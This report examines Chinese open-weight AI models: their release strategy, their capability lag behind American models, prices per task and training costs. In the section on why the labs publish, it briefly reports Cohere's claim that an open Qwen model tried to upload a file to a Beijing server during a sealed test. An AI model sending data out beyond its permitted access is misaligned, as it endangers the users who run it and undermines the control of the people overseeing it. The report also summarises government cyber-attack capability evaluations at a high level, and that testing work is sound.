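# Chinese open-weight AI models: state support, the cost gap with American frontier models, and safety governance

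## The Chinese labs and what open-weight release means

Open-weight AI models are published as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Since the start of 2025, a handful of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have released many of the strongest ones. Their models cost far less to use than the leading American models but are some months behind them in capability. Many developers have adopted them. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, cites figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such files, that put Chinese models at 41 percent of a year's downloads, the largest single share.

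The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them. But OpenAI has published an open-weight model called gpt-oss, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps its newest flagship model closed.

### Weights, tokens and prices

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the largest models now have trillions of them. When someone uses the model, software turns the text into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, about three quarters of an English word on average. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

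Training sets a model's weights. The software predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the Alibaba model underlying Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers and teaching it to decline some requests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, and a lab pays for it before it has sold anything.

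Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. Every request uses computing power, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users, while the cost of training stays the same however many people use the model.

Most of the Chinese models covered here use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to its launch post (DeepSeek, 2026). The model therefore uses less than 3 percent of its parameters on any given token, but all of them still have to be held in memory.

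Providers charge by the million tokens, usually more for output than for input. Many charge much less for cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and whose intermediate results it has kept. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.003 per million cached input tokens, $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Peak prices are double. Suppose a coding agent, a program that uses the model to work through a task step by step, reads a million tokens during one job, 900,000 of them from the cache, and writes 20,000. Off-peak, the cached input costs about 0.3 cents, the fresh input 1.5 cents and the output 1.2 cents, for a total of about three cents. Without caching, the same job would cost about 16 cents.

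The price per token can mislead because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job, so cost per task is a more useful measure. A model with half the price per token costs just as much to use if it needs twice as many tokens. Alibaba says its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, gets more done with fewer tokens than its predecessor, and that the average cost per task on the company's own internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

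### What a download gives

With a closed model, users send their text to a server that the developer or a partner controls. The operator can log, filter or refuse the request, close the account, or replace the model. DeepSeek replaced a model on its own hosted service in September 2026, when it began sending every request for V4-Pro to the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers of the service had no say in the change, but anyone who had already downloaded the V4-Pro weights could keep running them, because DeepSeek had no control over those copies.

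A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, illustrates both arrangements. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through those companies' commercial services. It downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so none of the test questions passed through a Chinese company. CAISI cautions that the Chinese labs' hosted services might produce different results, especially on safety, because a developer can put filters around a model that do not come with the weights.

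Whoever holds the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. The display maker BOE, for instance, used its own production data to build a model for its factories on top of Chinese open-weight ones. Users can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

Chinese companies and newspapers usually call open-weight models "open source", though People's Daily concedes that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Open-source software comes as code that a programmer can read, check and rebuild. Weights are closer to the finished program, and consist of numbers that nobody can interpret individually. Developers rarely publish the training data or the full training code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but can't reproduce it or establish what went into it. Moonshot went further than most with its Kimi K3, releasing a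 technical report and some of its training infrastructure along with the weights.

Running an open-weight model costs money even though the download is free. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each, so the model takes up roughly 2.8 terabytes. No single chip has that much memory, so a company needs to own or rent a rack of expensive processors to run it. Many users of open-weight models therefore pay a hosting company by the token, much as they would for a closed model, but they can choose among competing hosts.

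Licences also vary. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Z.ai wrote its own terms for *GLM-5.3*. These allow local use, fine-tuning and commercial products, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before selling access to the model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Moonshot asks large-scale business users of Kimi K3 to buy a commercial licence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), which draws on The New York Times. Z.ai's and Moonshot's terms both seem to be aimed at the big cloud companies that could otherwise resell the models without paying their makers.

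### The labs

Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for the lab's early work. DeepSeek's independence from outside investors is ending. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, gathered press reports from October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, the Chinese internet company.

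Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name many Chinese sources still use. Its models are called GLM. Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on January 8, 2026. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in mid-July 2026 at $65 billion, about ten times its value at listing.

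Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 and is its chief executive. Alibaba is one of its larger shareholders and also competes with it through its Qwen team.

Qwen is the model-building group inside Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company listed in New York and Hong Kong. Alibaba can profit indirectly from a free model by renting out the servers that run it. By March 2026, outside developers had built more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to Hugging Face data that Xinhua cited.

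MiniMax, a Shanghai company that former employees of the AI firm SenseTime started in 2021, went public in Hong Kong a day after Z.ai. It published the weights of its M1 and M2 language models in 2025, but much of its business is in video and sound. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported that MiniMax launched H3, which generates short video clips with audio, in July 2026.

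All five are commercial enterprises with private founders or public shareholders, though state-backed funds have bought into some of them, Z.ai included.

### Releases since January 2025

DeepSeek's R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, made the Chinese labs widely known abroad. The labs have released models a good deal faster since then. The dates below for DeepSeek's models come from the release list in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

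| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 |
| November 6, 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking |
| April 24, 2026 | DeepSeek V4, preview version |
| June 16, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
| July 27, 2026 | Weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| August 13, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, finished version |
| August 26, 2026 | Weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash |
| August 28, 2026 | Weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
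| September 10, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| Early November 2026 | Weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 16, 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, weights not published |

Some labs now release a model to paying customers before publishing its weights. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026) but did not publish the weights until August 28. It said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. The newest open flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro. On November 5, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the model had arrived on Hugging Face.

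Chinese labs decide model by model whether to release weights, and Alibaba has become more selective. In July it said it would publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. In August it released the smaller Flash version (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model*, 2026), and in November it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

### Why they publish

A free download is cheap advertising for a company that few foreign customers have heard of, and it lets others build products on the company's technology. But it doesn't guarantee wide reach. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. The usage figures that Chinese media often quote also need some care. People's Daily reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in one November week on OpenRouter, a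 marketplace that passes requests on to many models, and that they had led its rankings for 29 weeks. That count excludes customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

DeepSeek also believes that open release helps with hiring. Liang said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that giving work away earns a company respect, which attracts people. Outsiders also adapt the model to new languages, write software that runs it faster, and report faults, all without pay. Yang has said that foreign institutions now use Chinese open models as research samples, which in effect gives Moonshot free study of its product.

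Many foreign companies also mistrust servers in China and would never send customer records or source code to one, whatever the price. Running the model on their own machines removes that objection. But some buyers will still worry about the model itself, because in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment.

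A shortage of chips probably plays a part. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new users around the launch of Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. When foreign hosts run the model on their own hardware, more people can use it without adding to the load on Moonshot's. Licence fees would then bring in some of the income that Moonshot could not have earned by hosting the model itself.

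The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open-weight release. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) traces official support for open models to the national AI plan of 2017, which made openness one of its four basic principles years before anyone was releasing such models. In 2024 the foreign ministry announced a programme to share models and expertise with developing countries, and the "AI+" initiative of 2025 again promoted open models and international cooperation. Osaji thinks China wants to lead through adoption, with systems cheap and open enough for the rest of the world to build on, even if the most powerful model is American. Xinhua describes the aim more flatteringly, as closing a global "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, and casts the closed American approach as an oligopoly. The two accounts are compatible. Neither implies that Beijing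 orders the labs to release their models, and Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max suggests that it doesn't.

Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model and undercut its maker, so, as Osaji points out, open models are harder to make money from. The labs still sell hosting, agent products and custom fine-tuning, at rates far below those of their American rivals. Their lower prices could come from better engineering, training on the outputs of stronger models (known as distillation), state support, or a willingness to run at a loss. Open release also means that people whom a hosted service would have turned away can download the models for free.

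## How the models compare with American ones in capability and price

Capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a later model that matches it on the same tests. Measuring it takes judgement because two models rarely match on every test, so analysts must choose the tests, combine the results into a score and decide what counts as a match. Published estimates of the lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model, range from about two to eight months. Estimates of its cost relative to American models vary even more, from somewhat more expensive to one forty-fifth of the cost.

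### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI uses a version of item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams, with AI models in place of students and test tasks in place of questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100 percent as ability rises further above difficulty and zero as ability falls further below it.

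CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it runs many models on many tasks and finds the values that best fit the results. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high θ.

Under this formula, a model's odds on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in their abilities. The ratio between two models' odds is therefore the same on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds.

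CAISI (2026) scored V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99 percent of the time, and a user might never notice the difference. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

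The method assumes that one number can rank the models on everything, but the gap between them varies by test. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, while on a test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The 14-to-1 ratio averages over such differences, so a different choice of tests would change it.

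### CAISI's eight-month lag

CAISI converts the gap in points into months by plotting each country's record-setting models by release date and fitting a straight line to each series. The American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Comparing individual models gives the same gap, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, then the best model on sale, on April 23, 2026, one day before the preview of V4 Pro came out. A buyer choosing between them that week faced the full 460-point gap, regardless of the lag in months.

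DeepSeek's own technical report is more favourable. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both then about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included two held-out ones, whose problems are not public. The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved in CAISI's own runs.

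| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public, science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PortBench (held-out, rewriting programs) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out, abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three and well behind it on the last two. Public tests might make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is, for at least two reasons. On some tests, every strong model already scores above 90 percent, which leaves a better model little room to score higher. Labs can also train for the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a developer can build practice environments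 that closely mimic a public benchmark's tasks. American labs can do this too, so it explains V4 Pro's pattern only if DeepSeek did more of it or if its model had less underlying ability.

Held-out tests are the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. CAISI did take some care to be fair, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproducing the company's GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty installation.

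The lag may have shrunk since. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. But that evaluation no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the change of tests.

### UK AISI's cyber study

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only the skills needed to break into computer systems. In the first of its two parts, the models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. UK AISI graded these by the expertise a person would need: 18 suited a technically minded non-expert, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

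The second part used a "cyber range", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Each model started with a foothold in the network and had to carry out an attack of 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Both lagged further behind on the cyber range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old Anthropic model that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. Its internal tests of open-weight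 models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

UK AISI gives the range less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Difficulty with long plans would also affect work outside cybersecurity. V4 Pro also did relatively badly on PortBench, which requires long stretches of independent work, so short tests may understate how far it trails on the jobs people give to agents.

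The narrowing to 4 months may also be temporary. Two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. No open-weight model in the study had matched them, so the lag behind them could not yet be measured. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still well below the newest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

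### Why other estimates are lower

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By Mozilla's calculation, that length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model of the same date. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would disappear in about eleven months, but this projection is tentative because it relies on a short data series and what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's analysis.

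Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the study as partly advocacy, according to a TIME report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the study's figure agrees with one from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Epoch had found a lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly on its measure but shrunk on UK AISI's.

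Single models are hard to place precisely on such an index. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, with an error range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150), released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5 (158), released three days later. Some of the error is probably common to all the models and cancels out when they are compared, but an average over many releases is still more reliable than one model's score.

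Five estimates of V4 Pro's lag show how much the choice of tests matters. The shortest independent estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a developer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026). The developer looked up when a closed model first reached V4 Pro's score on the Intelligence Index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Tests | Comparable American model | Lag |
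|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | 32-step network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The lag grows as the tests become longer or less familiar. The Artificial Analysis index relies heavily on well-known benchmarks. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, and the two held-out tests lowered V4 Pro's score. Mozilla's and Epoch's four-month lags are averages for whichever open-weight model was best at the time, which was not always V4 Pro.

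Estimates of the lag also depend on the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match the first leading closed model of each technical era. They estimate 8.5 months for the reasoning-model era, which began in late 2024, and 4.8 to 6 months for the current era of agents. All these estimates count from public release, but American labs may finish a model long before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If Chinese labs release their models sooner after training, they are further behind American labs than the release dates suggest.

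The lag also depends on the task. By September 1, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mozilla. But on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

### What a task costs

CAISI and UK AISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of different American models, and their results differ widely. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. UK AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Each body counted only tasks that both models in its comparison could solve.

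Much of the difference comes from the choice of American model. CAISI excluded models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, with 749 points to V4 Pro's 800. That rule makes a huge price gap almost impossible, but it suits a buyer who wants V4 Pro's level of ability at the lowest price. UK AISI instead chose Opus 4.5, a former frontier model that V4 Pro had caught up with and that still had a frontier price.

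The ratio also depends on which Chinese model is compared. In the same study, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, only about two and a half times as much. The strongest open-weight models tend not to be the cheapest. Mozilla puts the September price of the best open-weight model at 60 percent of the index leader's and 30 percent of Fable 5's.

The date matters almost as much, because DeepSeek changed V4 Pro's prices twice in four months. The last column below shows what the coding job from the previous section, which uses 900,000 cached input tokens, 100,000 fresh input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, would cost under each price list.

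| Dollars per million tokens | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, as CAISI tested it in spring 2026 | 0.0145 | 1.74 | 3.48 | $0.26 |
| V4 Pro, before August 16 | 0.0036 | 0.435 | 0.87 | $0.06 |
| V4 Pro, after August 16, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $0.13 |
| V4 Pro, after August 16, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, spring 2026 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 4.50 | $0.23 |

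The second row comes from DeepSeek. In the later rows, the cached rates come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and the output rates from *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). The fresh-input rates are converted from the yuan prices that Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Each price in the second row is a quarter of the one in the first. If CAISI had repeated its comparison in July, with the same tasks and the same price for GPT-5.4 mini, it would have found V4 Pro 65 to 88 percent cheaper on every benchmark. The August increase reversed this by multiplying the price of fresh input by 3, output by 4.5 and cached input by 12 at peak times. At those prices, UK AISI's $0.28 task would have cost between $0.84 and $3.36, depending on the mix of tokens, and its ratio of 45 would have fallen to between 4 and 15.

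DeepSeek's peak hours run from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 Beijing time, which is evening and night in the United States. An American company using the service in office hours therefore pays the off-peak rate, while a European one pays the peak rate for much of the morning. These prices apply only to DeepSeek's own service. That service now runs the cheaper V4.1-Flash instead of V4 Pro, so customers' bills have fallen again, but they are paying for a different model.

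Some of the remaining difference comes from how many tokens each model uses. On the cyber range, where every run had the same limit of 100 million tokens, UK AISI put the cost at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, a ratio of 71. On the narrow tasks, where each model used as many tokens as it needed, the ratio was 45. V4 Pro probably used more tokens per task than Opus 4.5, or more of the expensive kinds.

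Counting only solved tasks also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a user retries a task until it succeeds, and each attempt is independent. On the task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 solves 61 percent of the time, V4 Pro needs ten attempts on average and GPT-5.5 needs about 1.6. V4 Pro would have to cost less than a sixth as much per attempt to be cheaper overall, and someone would still have to check the failed attempts. On easy tasks, the cheaper model keeps nearly all its price advantage.

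### How much of the price gap is time

The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly, whoever supplies it. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) puts the average fall since 2023 at 47 percent per quarter, or a factor of 13 per year. At that rate, prices fall tenfold in about eleven months. So if a Chinese model costs a tenth as much as an American one of equal capability, the market as a whole would probably reach the Chinese model's price about eleven months later.

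The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). It falls by a factor of 75 a year at first and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. At those rates, a tenfold price gap equals about six months of price declines near the frontier and a year and a half for older abilities. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

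In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) infers that open models threaten the American labs less than they seem to, because frontier models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. CAISI's comparison partly supports this. GPT-5.4 mini roughly matched V4 Pro's ability and launch price, and the very large price ratios appear only in comparisons with expensive flagship models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, even found the company's models behind American ones on cost.

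Not every buyer sees prices fall thirteenfold. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price per token fell by about half in a year. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes more than three years. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason. Epoch tracks the cheapest adequate model at each moment, while Zhu's index reflects what sellers across the market charge. The eleven-month figure therefore applies to a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears.

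Epoch's rate gives a rough estimate of how much of each price gap in UK AISI's study could come from the models' different release dates. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, and the average trend would cut the price by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. The actual ratio was 2.5, so the later release could account for nearly all of the gap. V4 Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5. In that time the price would fall by a factor of 2.9 on the average trend, or 6 at the faster rate for new capabilities, but V4 Pro's price in July was lower by a factor of 45.

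## What it costs to train these models

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the base model for R1, at $5.6 million. That figure covers only the chip time for one successful run, and is probably accurate for that. On the same basis, which excludes research costs, the strongest Chinese models of 2026 probably cost between $15 million and $50 million each. American labs pay 1.5 to 5 times as much for a final run, after adjusting for release dates. Without that adjustment, the popular claim that they pay ten times as much holds for some pairs of models.

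### Four sums under one name

People use "training cost" for at least four different sums. When labs publish a figure, it covers the final run, the chip time that produced the released weights. A second sum covers the months of research before that run, including small experiments, abandoned designs and failed runs. A third is the price of the chips, which many labs buy and use for several years of training and inference. A fourth covers salaries and data, including fees for experts who write or grade examples.

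Estimates of the cost of DeepSeek's V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Much of that spread probably comes from people counting different costs. Adding a chip's rent to its purchase price can count the same money twice, because the rent already covers part of the purchase price.

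Comparing the cost of a Chinese lab's final training run with total investment in AI data centres is even more misleading. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion, but estimates that the leading American developers combined use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of that spending therefore does not go towards training frontier models.

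### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training cost by stage.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (predicting text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (turning the model into an assistant) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
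| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate, not an amount anyone paid. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, but the table does not list the cost of training that model.

Outsiders can check the hours with a standard approximation:

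training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

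Dividing that by 2.664 million hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 has a peak of about 990 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35 percent of that peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. If DeepSeek had claimed only a million hours, its chips would have had to run at over 90 percent of the peak, which is implausibly high. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed, so the real utilisation was lower than 35 percent.

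*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip hours, close to DeepSeek's estimate. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing, so the assumed price alone can nearly halve the headline figure.

Neither check can confirm the number of training tokens. Anyone can count V3's parameters in the published weights, but the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens comes only from DeepSeek. Training on twice as many tokens would have cost roughly twice as much.

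### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software rewards good answers. A paper in Nature later put the cost of this step at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this comes on top of the cost of the base model. Together, the two runs cost about $5.9 million at the assumed rental price for the chips.

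DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 seems to cover more than training R1 itself. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* describes 80 hours of training on 512 H800s, which would cost about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A blog post, *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, adds 198 hours on the same chips for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, for a total of about $285,000. The rest may have paid for preparing training examples. The blog is a weak source, but its numbers fit the published total.

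The sum still omits salaries and the early experiments on smaller models, for which DeepSeek used older Nvidia A100 chips.

MiniMax published a similar figure for its M1 model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. But before that stage, MiniMax had trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, so by the formula this earlier training took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. At V3's efficiency and price, it would cost about $3.4 million, over six times the published figure.

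### The models of 2026

The opening summary of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, gives no cost, but it does give the parameter and token counts used in the formula. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times V3's total. At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training would cost about $16 million. The smaller V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations and about $4 million. That is less than the cost of V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the base version of Flash beat the base version of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most benchmarks.

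These estimates exclude post-training, which has probably grown a lot. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then distilled them into one model. Five thousand chip hours would hardly be enough for that. If post-training cost as much as pre-training, V4 Pro's final run would cost about $31 million.

Data from Anthropic suggest how much the later stages of training can matter. After pre-training, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But their scores on the company's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133, then to 140.5. A cost estimate based only on pre-training tokens leaves out whatever Anthropic spent to achieve those gains.

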